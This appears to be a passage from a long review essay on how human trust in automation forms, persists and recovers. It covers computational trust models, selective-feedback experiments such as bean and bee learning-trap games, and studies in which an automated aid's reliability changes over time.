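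Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by searching for a good fit, so these percentages do not show how well the model predicts new data. Their checks on one condition, where the fit was 79%, better indicate which parts of the model the data support. Removing the threshold cuts the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators then switch constantly between modes. Making the display almost uninformative cuts it to 35%, but letting trust follow belief without delay lowers it only to 77%. The data therefore strongly favour a threshold but provide little evidence about whether trust lags behind belief.

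The experiment did not test hidden automation. Every trial began in automatic mode, and the automation's capability stayed the same throughout a trial, so even an operator who switched to manual within seconds had seen how well the automation worked in that trial. Gao and Lee therefore reasonably treated information about the automation's capability as mode-independent, and only information about manual control as mode-dependent. Starting every trial in automatic mode gave operators the kind of compulsory exposure that prevents under-trust from sustaining itself.

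Manual control suggests how initial beliefs work when performance is hidden. When Gao and Lee gave the simulated operators a very low initial belief in the automation, the fit barely changed, at 75%, because operators could see how the automation performed and soon corrected their belief. A very low initial belief in their own manual skill reduced the fit to 29%. The simulated operators could correct that belief only by taking over.

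The often-cited difference between the two kinds of automation comes from a further simulation that was not based on data from human operators. Gao and Lee kept manual capability constant, let the automation fail and recover, and ran the model once with performance always visible and once with performance visible only during use. Reliance was the same in both runs until the automation recovered. Simulated operators then returned to the visible automation sooner and were more likely to rely on it appropriately. Trust was equally slow to change in both runs, so the difference came only from the information operators had about the automation's performance. Lee and See had already suggested this explanation for the incomplete recovery in Lee and Moray's pump experiment, and Gao and Lee add that it could explain why people in some other studies returned to the automation quickly. It is a good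 hypothesis, but those studies differed in other ways too.

They acknowledge that the model has limits. Capability is hard to estimate as a single number in a complex system, and equating it with the absence of faults may be wrong where outside disturbances matter. Many systems don't divide neatly into automatic and manual. A good fit on one task also doesn't show that the model would fit others, so they call for data from a wider range of settings.

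### What happens to a belief with no evidence

Of the model's assumptions, the return to an initial belief matters most for under-trust, but it has very little support. In the pasteurisation data, it could affect only beliefs about manual control. Gao and Lee found that setting *b*₀ to 50 for those beliefs, rather than much lower or higher, improved the fit by 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three.

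Yet the outcome of the worked example depends largely on *b*₀. With an initial belief of 0.9, the user returns to the automation after two trials if *b*₀ is 1, after 12 if it is 10, and after 111 if it is 100. The return after two trials is sooner than that of a user who can watch the repaired automation work. If *b*₀ is extremely large, the belief barely changes, and without noise the user stays on manual indefinitely.

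In *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Gao and Lee's ideas in ACT-R, a general computer model of human perception, memory and action. The task was to keep a moving circle on a winding line, with the option of handing the steering to an automatic controller. They assumed that trust changes only while the controller is steering, and self-confidence only while the person is. Trust therefore stays frozen after someone switches to manual, and they will reconsider the controller only if their own steering gets bad enough to bring self-confidence down to the level of that trust.

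Morita and colleagues compared the model with 63 participants who did the task at 25 combinations of manual and automatic capability. The best version accounted for 94.5% of the variation in how much people used the controller, although it switched modes more often than they did. This close match doesn't test the assumption that trust stays the same while the controller is off. Capability stayed constant during each 40-second run, so the controller never improved while it was off, and all four versions they compared made the same assumption.

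Memory is a third possibility. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models a user who stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome, and judges the options by recalling similar cases. The user stores an outcome only for the option they chose. A memory's strength is inversely proportional to the square root of its age, so a failure one trial ago is about 4.5 times as strong as a success 20 trials ago. A hundred trials later, it is only 9% stronger. Trust could therefore recover somewhat without new evidence, because the failure no longer stands out from the user's other memories. This recovery does not require the user to go back to a first impression.

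In this model too, early failures cause a lasting drop in use of the automated aid. The simulated user searches aerial images with help from either an instant automated aid, which is right 70% of the time, or a human commander, who is always right but takes five seconds. Lebiere and colleagues sabotaged the aid in about 7% of trials. When they spread the failures evenly, the model chose the commander in 27% to 40% of trials, depending on what information the display gave about the aid. When they put the same number of failures in the first third, this rose to between 34% and 49%. The model picks whichever helper it predicts will be faster. It used the aid less after early failures even though its final estimate of the aid's overall reliability, 0.81 to 0.83, was no lower than in undisturbed runs.

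Depending on which model is right, the same operator with the same history might gradually return to the automation, stay away for good, return part of the way or, as in the model behind *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, lose still more trust. Separating these possibilities would require an experiment that repeatedly measures trust in a system while it is out of sight, among people who began with different expectations.

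### When using a system doesn't reveal its errors

Gao and Lee's equations explain much less about over-trust, because they assume that people who use automation can see how well it performs. Users therefore correct their over-trust without first having to change their behaviour, and a poor display only delays the correction. In the worked example, if the automation's capability had stayed at 0.3, the user would have switched it off after two trials with *b*₁ = 2, and after 55 with *b*₁ = 100.

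Over-trust or under-trust can become permanent if people learn the truth in only some cases. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, consider someone who makes high-stakes decisions with a machine's advice, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform biopsies. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor. The doctor uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the machine is better, but only after doing a biopsy, because only a biopsy reveals whether the patient needed one.

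Suppose a better machine correctly classifies 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 90% of those who don't, a worse machine manages 80% for both groups, and the doctor's own accuracy is 85%. A doctor who trusts the machine biopsies only the patients it flags, and their confidence in it rises with each correct flag and falls with each false alarm. A large part of the better machine's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms, but the doctor never gives it credit for the ones it avoids, because those patients don't get biopsies.

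If fewer than about 40% of patients need a biopsy, false alarms make the doctor's confidence in the machine fall on average, even when the machine is better than the doctor. Eventually the doctor goes back to their own judgement. They then do biopsies on the patients they would have picked themselves and can compare the machine's advice with the results, which raises their confidence again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends. If more than about 60% of patients need a biopsy, most of the machine's flags are correct even when it is worse than the doctor, and the doctor may become ever more certain that it is better than they are.

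In this model, over-trust is the only mistaken belief that can become permanent. Distrust of a better machine doesn't persist forever, because a doctor who ignores the machine still hears its advice. The doctor therefore keeps getting evidence, unlike an operator who has switched off a pump controller.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who choose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI system's answer unchecked or check it. Checking shows them how good the answer was. Accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker signal that tends to be too favorable, so they count some bad answers as better than they were, much like the user in the earlier example who assumes that every output is fine unless they find an error. When users could also see others accepting answers unchecked and took this as a reason to do the same, a measure of harm from unchecked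 errors rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Biswas presents the model as a way to isolate mechanisms, and its results are hypotheses about real users.

### Models in which evidence always arrives

Many models of trust have no such loop. Guo and Yang's model uses a Beta distribution, as in the earlier example of the user who gave up on an aid, but weights failures and successes differently. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the three regularities behind this approach: trust depends on its previous level, failures affect it more than successes do, and it stabilises with experience. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the model assumes the user learns immediately after every task how the automation did. A user in this model could therefore switch the automation off and keep learning about it.

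Even so, such a user can under-trust a system indefinitely. If the user weighs failures twice as heavily as successes, trust in a 90% reliable system settles at about 0.82. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from how the user weighs the evidence.

Full feedback is also common in experiments. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* examines how people revise their estimates when they see each of the automation's decisions and whether it was correct. Studies like this help work out the learning rule in Gao and Lee's model, which applies when performance is visible, but they can't show what happens when the evidence people see depends on whether they use the automation.

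Experimental data can also cast doubt on the learning rule itself. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026; a different Biswas) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people learned whether an AI system had been correct each time, whether or not they had used its answer. In Gao and Lee's equations, belief changes a little whenever it differs from what the user sees, but 67.3% of the changes in reported belief in these trials were exactly zero. Reported belief was more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected, and when it did change, it changed a lot.

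People may therefore update in occasional jumps that look smooth only when averaged, although Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report could also result from rounding or from a change too small to report. If the jumps are real, the three-trial recovery in the worked example is too simple. Some users would return to the repaired automation after a single good run, while others would leave it switched off even after watching a series of good runs.

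## Experiments in which people see results only for what they choose

Gao and Lee had no data on operators who couldn't see how a controller would perform when they weren't using it, but psychologists have run experiments on people in much the same position. Participants in these experiments get selective feedback, meaning they learn about a bean, a bee or a stranger only if they risk choosing it. Several of the experiments include a second group with full feedback, who make the same choices but also see what the options they rejected would have brought. Participants are assigned to groups at random, so the two groups should be equally averse to losses and equally quick to learn. If the selective group ends up more pessimistic, the likely cause is the information it didn't get.

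### The hot stove effect

People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change, and this is usually explained by a trait, such as a dislike of uncertainty. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argue that learners can look averse to risk simply because they repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. They named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

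Suppose a gamble wins 10 points 60% of the time and loses 10 points otherwise, for an average gain of 2 points a round. Doing nothing earns no points. A learner plays until their total falls below zero, then quits for good. Four in ten learners lose the first round and quit at once. Others quit later, when losses wipe out their earlier wins and push their total below zero. In the end, two thirds of learners give up a gamble that would have gained them points on average. If the gamble gave exactly 2 points every round, nobody would quit. The rule therefore drives learners away from options whose results vary, even though they have no dislike of risk.

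When the odds are reversed, every learner quits, after five rounds on average. Similarly, most users in the earlier example soon stopped using the aid that was 50% reliable.

Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who keep using an option they think badly of, but choose it less often. Suppose an option is worth zero on average, and the first try gives +10 or −10 with equal probability. People with a good start try it nine more times, and people with a bad start try it once more. The later tries average zero, so the first group's estimate falls to +1 on average (10 points over ten tries), while the second group's rises only to −5 (−10 points over two). The average estimate across everyone is −2, though the true value is 0. By the same logic, operators who use a distrusted controller only occasionally would tend to stay too pessimistic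 about it for a long time, even though they keep learning about it.

### What full feedback changes

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) tested people with a computer game in which players survive by eating beans that differ in shape and number of speckles. A good bean adds 10 units of energy and a bad one takes 10 away. Players start with 100 units and lose one in each of the 108 rounds, so a player who refuses every bean dies. Each of the 36 different beans appears three times, and no simple rule separates the good from the bad. In a test afterwards, 88 students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

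Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether bad experiences are simply easier to remember. In it, 208 students played for points. Half saw a bean's effect only if they accepted it, while the other half also saw what a rejected bean would have done. Players with selective feedback learned the bad beans much better than the good ones, but players with full feedback learned both equally well. If losses were more memorable, the full-feedback group should also have learned the bad beans better. Telling players to win points or to avoid losing them made no difference.

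Both groups were about equally accurate overall, but players who got selective feedback more often mistook good beans for bad ones.

Fazio and colleagues also describe a simple neural network trained on the same beans. With full feedback, it made no errors. When it got feedback only on the beans it "ate", it correctly identified nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. The network had no fear of losses, so the pattern can occur without such fear.

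Full feedback didn't remove all pessimism, though. When players judged beans they had never seen, they called about 57% of them bad, with no reliable difference between the feedback groups. The network showed no such extra bias. Players seem to have given more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a bad one than to a good one. Similarly, people who have seen one automated system perform well may still expect the next to perform badly.

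A 2010 study by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning made the same comparison with strangers. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in a game played for money. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that there were 120 participants and the stake was €7.50. According to an Association for Psychological Science summary, participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Participants who got feedback on every stranger became less cynical than those who got feedback only on the strangers they had trusted and those who got none.

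Selective feedback during an experiment can't explain why people were too cynical when it began, although selective feedback earlier in their lives could. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, an account of later work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions another explanation, that people underestimate others' trustworthiness to avoid serious mistakes ("better safe than sorry"). Caution could produce a low first estimate, and selective feedback could then keep it low.

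### A rule that works too well to question

In the hot stove effect, people reject an option because of their own bad luck with it, but they can also reject one that has never given them a bad result. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a "learning trap" as a stable false belief that people form despite extensive experience, and shows how one can arise when people generalise too far.

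Participants collected honey from cartoon bees that varied in features such as markings and number of legs. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features together, for example stripes and six legs. Participants gained 1 point for approaching a safe bee, lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one, and gained nothing for avoiding a bee. Of every 16 bees, 12 were safe. Someone who learned the full rule would therefore gain 12 points per 16 bees, while someone who approached them all would gain nothing overall, because the four dangerous bees would cancel the 12 points from the safe ones.

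A person who avoids every six-legged bee earns 8. They never get stung, but each time they pass up four safe bees that have six legs like the dangerous ones. They do fairly well and get no unpleasant surprises, so, like the pump operator, they have little reason to reconsider. An operator could fall into this kind of trap by switching off a controller for all products because it fails on one difficult product.

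*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than 25% of Rich and Gureckis's participants learned the full rule with selective feedback, while most did with full feedback. Li and colleagues' own experiment, with 215 adults, found the same difference. Under the original payoffs, 39% of the selective-feedback group used a one-feature rule in the final test. Full feedback roughly quadrupled the odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule.

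The original result has also been replicated twice, according to FORRT's *The limits of learning*. One of the replications, by Ostrowski and colleagues in 2023, found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original. This replication record is better than that of Muir and Moray's experiments on trust and monitoring.

### Hearsay and early losses

A mistaken belief can come from other people. In another of Fazio and colleagues' experiments, 75 students read notes, supposedly from earlier players, saying either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. The advice was true for some students and false for others.

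Players who wrongly believed the beans were good ate them and lost energy. By a bean's fourth appearance, they were avoiding these beans as often as players who had received a correct warning. Players who wrongly believed the beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 appearances, and they did much worse on these beans in the final test than any other group. A minority tried the beans anyway and could find out they were good.

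The more often players had eaten the beans that really were good, the better they classified them in the test (a correlation of 0.89). Part of this correlation must arise because people who have discovered a good bean keep eating it. But Fazio and colleagues found that the false warning did harm partly by affecting the choice players made when they first saw such a bean, before they had any experience of it.

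An earlier version of the experiment used a milder warning, a note from a single player, and only about half of the participants acted on it. The difference between false optimism and false pessimism appeared only among those who did. This suggests that an automated system's bad reputation can do lasting harm if users take it seriously enough to avoid trying the system.

First-hand experience can have the same effect if losses come early. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) gave 456 people 96 rounds of a similar bee game, followed by a test, and varied the order of the first 24 rounds. In the "early loss" order, participants met dangerous bees before they had seen one of the safe types. In the "late loss" order, they could try every safe type first. The table shows which rule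 participants used in the test.

| Feedback | Order of the first rounds | Full rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 72% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| Full | Early loss | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Full | Late loss | 83.8% | 3.7% | 12.5% |
| Selective | Random | 48% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| Selective | Early loss | 40% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Selective | Late loss | 54% | 28.9% | 17.1% |

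When participants saw results only for the bees they chose, an early loss doubled the share of people in the trap. When they saw results for every bee, an early loss made little difference, because they soon learned that they were rejecting safe bees. Lebiere and colleagues' simulated users similarly turned away from an aid that failed early.

Liu and colleagues' statistical model supports an effect of feedback less strongly than the table suggests. Across all rounds, the main effect of feedback was not significant (*p* = 0.489), and the change in that effect over time was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). By the test, however, the percentages correspond to 70 of 226 people in the trap with selective feedback and 13 of 230 with full feedback, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because a trap takes time to form, an analysis that includes the early rounds will tend to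 understate the final difference.

With selective feedback, participants who mostly used the full rule finished with an average of 123 points, compared with 98 for those in the trap, who mostly used a one-feature rule, and 85 for those who followed neither. The one-feature rule wasted some opportunities, but participants still did better with it than with no rule.

Liu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who had fallen into the trap often failed to notice when the rewards changed. The pump operator is in a similar situation after the repair. Fazio and colleagues give an older parallel from animal research, in which an animal that has learned to leave part of its cage to escape electric shocks keeps leaving long after the shocks have stopped.

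### What helps people escape

More practice rarely helps people escape the trap. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites data in which fewer than 5% of people who fell into it early on escaped, despite many more rounds. It also reports that Rich and Gureckis tried several remedies, including giving each bee unique features, making the outcomes partly random and hiding some of the features. These either left the trap as common as before or made it harder to learn anything at all.

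Changing the order of events didn't reliably help people either. Liu and colleagues expected the late-loss order to protect people, but the table shows no sign of this in the selective group. When they repeated the experiment with more abstract pictures, fewer people fell into the trap, but no more of them found the full rule. A third version, in which dangerous bees appeared more often early on, also didn't help people find the rule.

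Encouraging people to take chances works better. In one of Fazio and colleagues' experiments, players who solved mazes in which an animal looked for food, and played a game about winning points, accepted 69% of beans. Players who solved mazes in which the animal fled a predator, and played a game about avoiding losses, accepted 56%. In another experiment, players accepted 73% of beans when good ones earned them 10 points and bad ones lost them 2, and 63% when those values were swapped. Both kinds of encouragement reduced the gap between what players learned about good and bad beans, but neither closed it. Neither improved overall accuracy, so players apparently got better at judging good beans but worse at judging bad ones. A campaign to get people to use an automated system more could have the same drawback.

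Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs in the bee game, so that approaching most bees lost 1 point and only approaching bees with both special features earned 3. With selective feedback, this made the odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule about eight times as high. They think that frequent losses made people pay closer attention. But the reversal also changes what people see when they follow a one-feature rule. They now approach four bees that lose them points along with the four that earn points, and they see the losses. Under the original payoffs, they avoided four safe bees and never found out that those bees were safe. This difference alone might explain much of the improvement.

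Watching somebody else choose can also help. Hayes and colleagues let people learn the bee game alone, then showed them 32 choices by another, simulated player, but not the results of those choices. Nearly 40% of the people in the trap who watched a player use the full rule were using it by the end, while 93% of those who watched a player with their own one-feature rule kept that rule.

Watching a player who was also wrong could help people out of the trap. In a second experiment, some people in the trap watched a player who relied on the wrong single feature, but a different one from theirs, and around 30% of them went on to discover the full rule. That player approached some of the bees they had been avoiding, which probably prompted them to try these bees too. Nearly everyone who already knew the full rule kept it, whatever they watched. But many who hadn't settled on a rule adopted the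 one they saw, even when it was the bad one, so an example can also lead people into a trap.

Both of Hayes and colleagues' experiments used small groups, with about 50 trapped learners in each. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) also found that watching a partner helped some people, but most trapped learners stayed trapped even after seeing the best rule in use. Their main difficulty was working out what rule the partner was following. The two studies' results mostly agree, since more than half of the trapped learners in Hayes and colleagues' experiments also failed to find the full rule.

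People also differ in how much they explore. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave a task with a learning trap to adults and to children of preschool and early school age. The children explored more and learned the task's true structure better than the adults did. However, exploring can give worse results in the short run, so an adult in charge of a pasteurisation plant has good reasons to explore less than a young child would.

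### From beans to automated systems

Because the pump controller is mode-dependent, its operator, like a bean player, sees results only for what they choose. The experiments therefore support the argument that under-trust can persist. A display that shows what an idle system would have done corresponds to full feedback, the only change that removed the difference in learning between good and bad beans. The experiments with other players suggest that seeing a colleague use the controller may help an operator, even if the operator doesn't hear how well it works.

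These games make under-trust look easier to correct than it would be in a plant. Each bean is always good or always bad, so one taste shows which it is. The controller's reliability is a probability, so the operator may need to see many good runs before trusting it. The operator also risks more, because a bad run can spoil a batch of milk, whereas a wrong guess in the games loses a few points.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Bean players have to tell 36 similar objects apart, and some of their errors must come from that difficulty. An operator with one controller doesn't have it. Rejecting a bean or a bee has the same known result every time, so the games don't cover an operator who goes back to the controller because manual control has started to go badly. The games also last for minutes or hours, so they can't show whether distrust fades over a year.

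The experiments provide much less evidence about over-trust. Players who wrongly thought a bean was good learned the truth within a few rounds, but only because the game displayed the loss for five seconds each time they ate one. A reader who accepts a fluent but wrong translation sees no such loss. To reproduce that situation, the experimenters would have to hide the energy meter, charge players to see it, and measure how often they paid. Without such a test, the evidence of quick recovery from false optimism applies only to systems whose failures are obvious to their users.

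## Experiments in which an automated system gets better or worse

The pump controller improved after its repair, but nothing in the bean and bee games improved after a player had rejected it. To study outdated distrust, experimenters have to change a system's reliability partway through and measure whether trust changes too.

### Faults in a simulated pump

Lee and Moray ran an experiment of this kind in 1992 with the pasteurisation plant. Operators ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust had been rising slowly, and it dropped sharply after each fault.

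Lee and See write that trust did not fully recover, but Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, write that it recovered shortly afterwards. Both could be right if most of the lost trust returned within a few trials and the rest didn't.

Lee and Moray fitted a model in which trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. Because earlier trust carries over, a single fault lowers several later ratings. In the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee also found that the effects of brief and continuous faults spread over several trials. Slow updating therefore probably explains part of the shortfall.

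Missing evidence may explain some of the rest, as Lee and See suggested. Operators who had taken over a pump could see the plant's output but not how the controller would have performed, although if the fault was in the pump itself, they could at least have noticed when it ended. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because operators chose when to take over, so those who saw the least of the controller were likely those who trusted it least to begin with.

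Lee's thesis also reports that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This supports the argument that over-trusting users check too little. The other evidence for that argument comes from Muir and Moray's experiments, which an attempted replication failed to reproduce. Lee's finding fits poorly with the idea that people stop paying attention to automation they distrust, a leading explanation of the next result.

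### An aid that improves while trust falls

Rittenberg and colleagues used a much simpler task. Their participants, mostly psychology students at Dalhousie University, played geologists who sorted soil samples by colour. On each trial they saw an automated aid's recommendation, blue or orange, and then, for 1.2 seconds, an image made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. They then chose a colour themselves. Participants completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50. Every ten trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

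For 53 participants, the aid began at 50% reliability, no better than chance, and improved by ten percentage points per block until it was perfect. For another 45, it began perfect and declined to 50%. The experimenters told everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary between locations, but not when or in which direction.

In the group with the declining aid, trust rose slightly at first, then fell after a delay. In the group with the improving aid, trust fell steadily, and it didn't rise even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes.

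Participants saw the aid's advice on every trial, whether or not they followed it, but nobody showed them the right answer. They could judge the aid only against their own impression of an image that was almost evenly split. Dalhousie's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, suggests that people who started with a poor aid soon decided its advice wasn't worth considering, and then checked it less and less.

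Trust followed reliability more closely when participants had more confidence in their own ability, which fits this explanation because people who relied on their own judgement to check the aid would show that pattern. But missing evidence explains only why trust failed to recover, not why it kept falling, since someone who learns nothing new has no reason to trust the aid more or less. Trust fell in both groups, so some of the decline may have come from boredom, or from frustration with a nearly impossible task.

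A second experiment counts against boredom as the full explanation. Rittenberg and colleagues gave 49 new participants an aid that started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. They conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is reasonably reliable, and suggest a rough target of 70%.

The comparison behind that advice is weak, though the advice may still be sensible. The researchers recruited the 70% group separately and compared it with existing data from the 50% group, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In the first block, the people with the better aid trusted it less than the other group trusted theirs.

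The rise in trust also did not lead people to make full use of the aid. The 70% group's accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% throughout. Since the aid was always right in the last three blocks, the group was rejecting correct advice on 15% to 20% of those trials.

### Trust and dependence

In the group whose aid started at 50%, accuracy rose as the aid improved, even though trust was falling. Rittenberg and colleagues took this as a sign that participants were still using the advice. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured use of the advice directly. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers defined dependence as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer. As before, participants always saw the advice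 but were never shown the right answer.

Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They dropped 59 whose unaided answers were so poor that they probably weren't trying, which left 40 in each group. The schedules again ran from 50% to 100% and from 100% to 50%.

This time trust stayed flat in both groups, so the earlier fall did not recur. Dependence rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the declining one. Neither trend was significant (*p* = 0.15 and 0.05), but the difference between them was (*p* < 0.001). Final accuracy was higher when the aid was more reliable.

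Participants' accuracy would have followed the aid's reliability even if they had learned nothing, so it is not evidence that they had learned how good the aid was and acted on it without changing their stated trust. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time alone and switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, however good the aid is. Their final accuracy will be 57.5% with an aid that is right half the time and 82.5% with a perfect one.

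Even a rise in dependence doesn't have to involve learning. When this person disagrees with an aid that is right 50% of the time, they are wrong 35% of the time. When they disagree with a perfect aid, they are always wrong. People are often less sure of their wrong answers, so this person might give up wrong answers 60% of the time and right ones 50% of the time. Their dependence would then rise from about 54% to 60% as the aid improves, only because they are wrong in more of their disagreements.

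The same person would also find it hard to notice the improvement. They would agree with the 50% aid half the time and with the perfect aid 65% of the time. If they treated their own answers as correct, the perfect aid would look only 65% reliable. This kind of evidence is very weak, and it is weakest for the people who most need help.

### Showing the right answer

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave participants the feedback that the earlier studies had left out. They kept the colour task and the two reliability schedules, and recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk. After every trial, participants saw the right answer and whether they had got it, so they could judge the aid on all 300 trials, including those on which they had rejected its advice. Holland and Neyedli expected trust to follow reliability. If a lack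 of evidence had kept trust low, trust should now have risen as the aid improved.

Trust stayed level in both groups as the aids' reliability changed. People who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who began with the 50% aid. The analysis found no sign that this difference shrank, although the two aids had swapped reliability levels by the last block. Self-confidence didn't change either. Accuracy followed the aid's reliability, more strongly in the group whose aid got worse, which suggests that this group relied on the aid more.

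Holland and Neyedli think the feedback may have stabilised trust, but trust was just as stable in the 2024 experiment, without feedback. The difference was that the groups trusted their aids equally in 2024 and unequally in 2025. Perhaps the feedback helped people tell a good aid from a bad one at the start, and they then stopped revising their opinion.

This result is a problem for the claim that over-trust and under-trust persist because evidence is missing. The screen showed the aid's successes and errors, yet people continued to under-trust a perfect aid and over-trust a failing one. The over-trust looks like automation bias, in which people have the evidence but don't use it.

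The reported test of the difference between groups has 452 degrees of freedom, far too many for 80 people. This suggests that the analysis treated each person's six block averages as if they came from six different people, which exaggerates the evidence that the groups differed. In the worst case, the test statistic of 28.1 should be about a sixth as large, which would still be just significant. More importantly, such an analysis makes changes within people harder to detect because it doesn't separate them from differences between people. It could have missed a modest rise or fall in trust.

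Inattention could also explain the flat trust ratings. Holland and colleagues had discarded two fifths of their recruits from the same website, but the 2025 paper mentions no such screening. People who weren't paying attention would have given much the same ratings whatever the screen showed. If they also clicked on whatever the aid recommended, their accuracy would still have risen and fallen with the aid's reliability.

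### People who keep track

Students in a series of Australian experiments did notice when an automated aid's reliability changed. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, had them sort ships into types with the aid's help. For each ship, a student chose a type, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The student then saw the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would get the next ship right. As in Holland and Neyedli's study, students could check the aid's answer every time, whether or not they had relied on it.

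In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another, it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, then returned to 90% for the last 80. Nobody told the students about the changes. On average, their estimates moved towards the aid's actual reliability after each change, but they lagged behind and never quite reached it. A period of low reliability also lowered later estimates, despite the feedback.

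*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* tested several learning rules, plus a baseline with no learning, on data from 240 students in these two experiments and a similar one. A version of the delta rule, which works like Gao and Lee's belief equation, performed best overall. Under this rule, the estimate of the aid's reliability moves a fraction *α* of the way towards 1 each time the aid is right, or towards 0 each time it is wrong.

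In the best-performing version, a person keeps two estimates, a slow one with *α* around 0.03 and a fast one with *α* around 0.35. They report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than about 0.3, a gap that suggests something has changed.

Suppose both estimates are at 0.90 and the aid makes two mistakes in a row. The slow estimate falls to 0.85 and the fast one to 0.38, so the person reports 0.38. If the aid gets the next ship right, the fast estimate rises to 0.60, the difference between the estimates drops below 0.3, and the person goes back to reporting 0.85. Someone who learns like this will seem to lose trust suddenly. They will seem to regain it almost as fast, but only if they see the aid's next success.

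At learning rates this slow, an experiment can end before trust has recovered. At a rate of 0.03, a person closes about 70% of the gap between their estimate and the truth over 40 ships. At 0.01, the average in some conditions, they close only a third. If the experiment stopped there, their trust would look stuck even though they were using all the evidence they had.

However, slow learning can't explain Holland and Neyedli's result. Someone who started their 300 trials with an estimate of 0.70 and learned at a rate of 0.03 would, on average, finish at 0.97 with the improving aid and 0.53 with the declining one. Even at a rate of 0.01, they would finish at 0.87 and 0.63. In the experiment, the people with the declining aid were more trusting throughout.

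The students kept track of the aid's performance and the Mechanical Turk participants apparently didn't, perhaps partly because they were asked different questions. The students had to estimate the aid's chances of being right after every ship, which probably made them keep count. Holland and Neyedli asked the Mechanical Turk participants every ten trials whether they could trust the system, and a person may notice that an aid has been right lately without being ready to call it trustworthy.

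The size of each change may also matter. In the learning study, among students whose behavior was clearly best described by one rule, that rule was the "no updating" baseline for only 4% when reliability dropped to 30%, compared with 26% when it dropped to 50% and 47% when it dropped to 70%. The Dalhousie aids changed in steps of only ten points, which is even less noticeable. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) also found that people's observations of changes in reliability differed from what would be expected from the probabilities. But small steps can't fully explain the results, because the improving aid made about 25 mistakes in its first block and none in its last, a difference that anyone still looking at the feedback could hardly have missed.

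### Trust in a car that swerves

The fastest recovery of trust occurred in a driving simulator. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people take three motorway drives of about 15 minutes each in a simulated car that steered itself, and let them watch YouTube videos on the way. On the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half of the participants and late for the others. Participants rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

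In the group with early failures, trust fell after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was already higher than at the previous rating, and it later recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the car failed, and went back to their videos just as quickly once it steered properly again.

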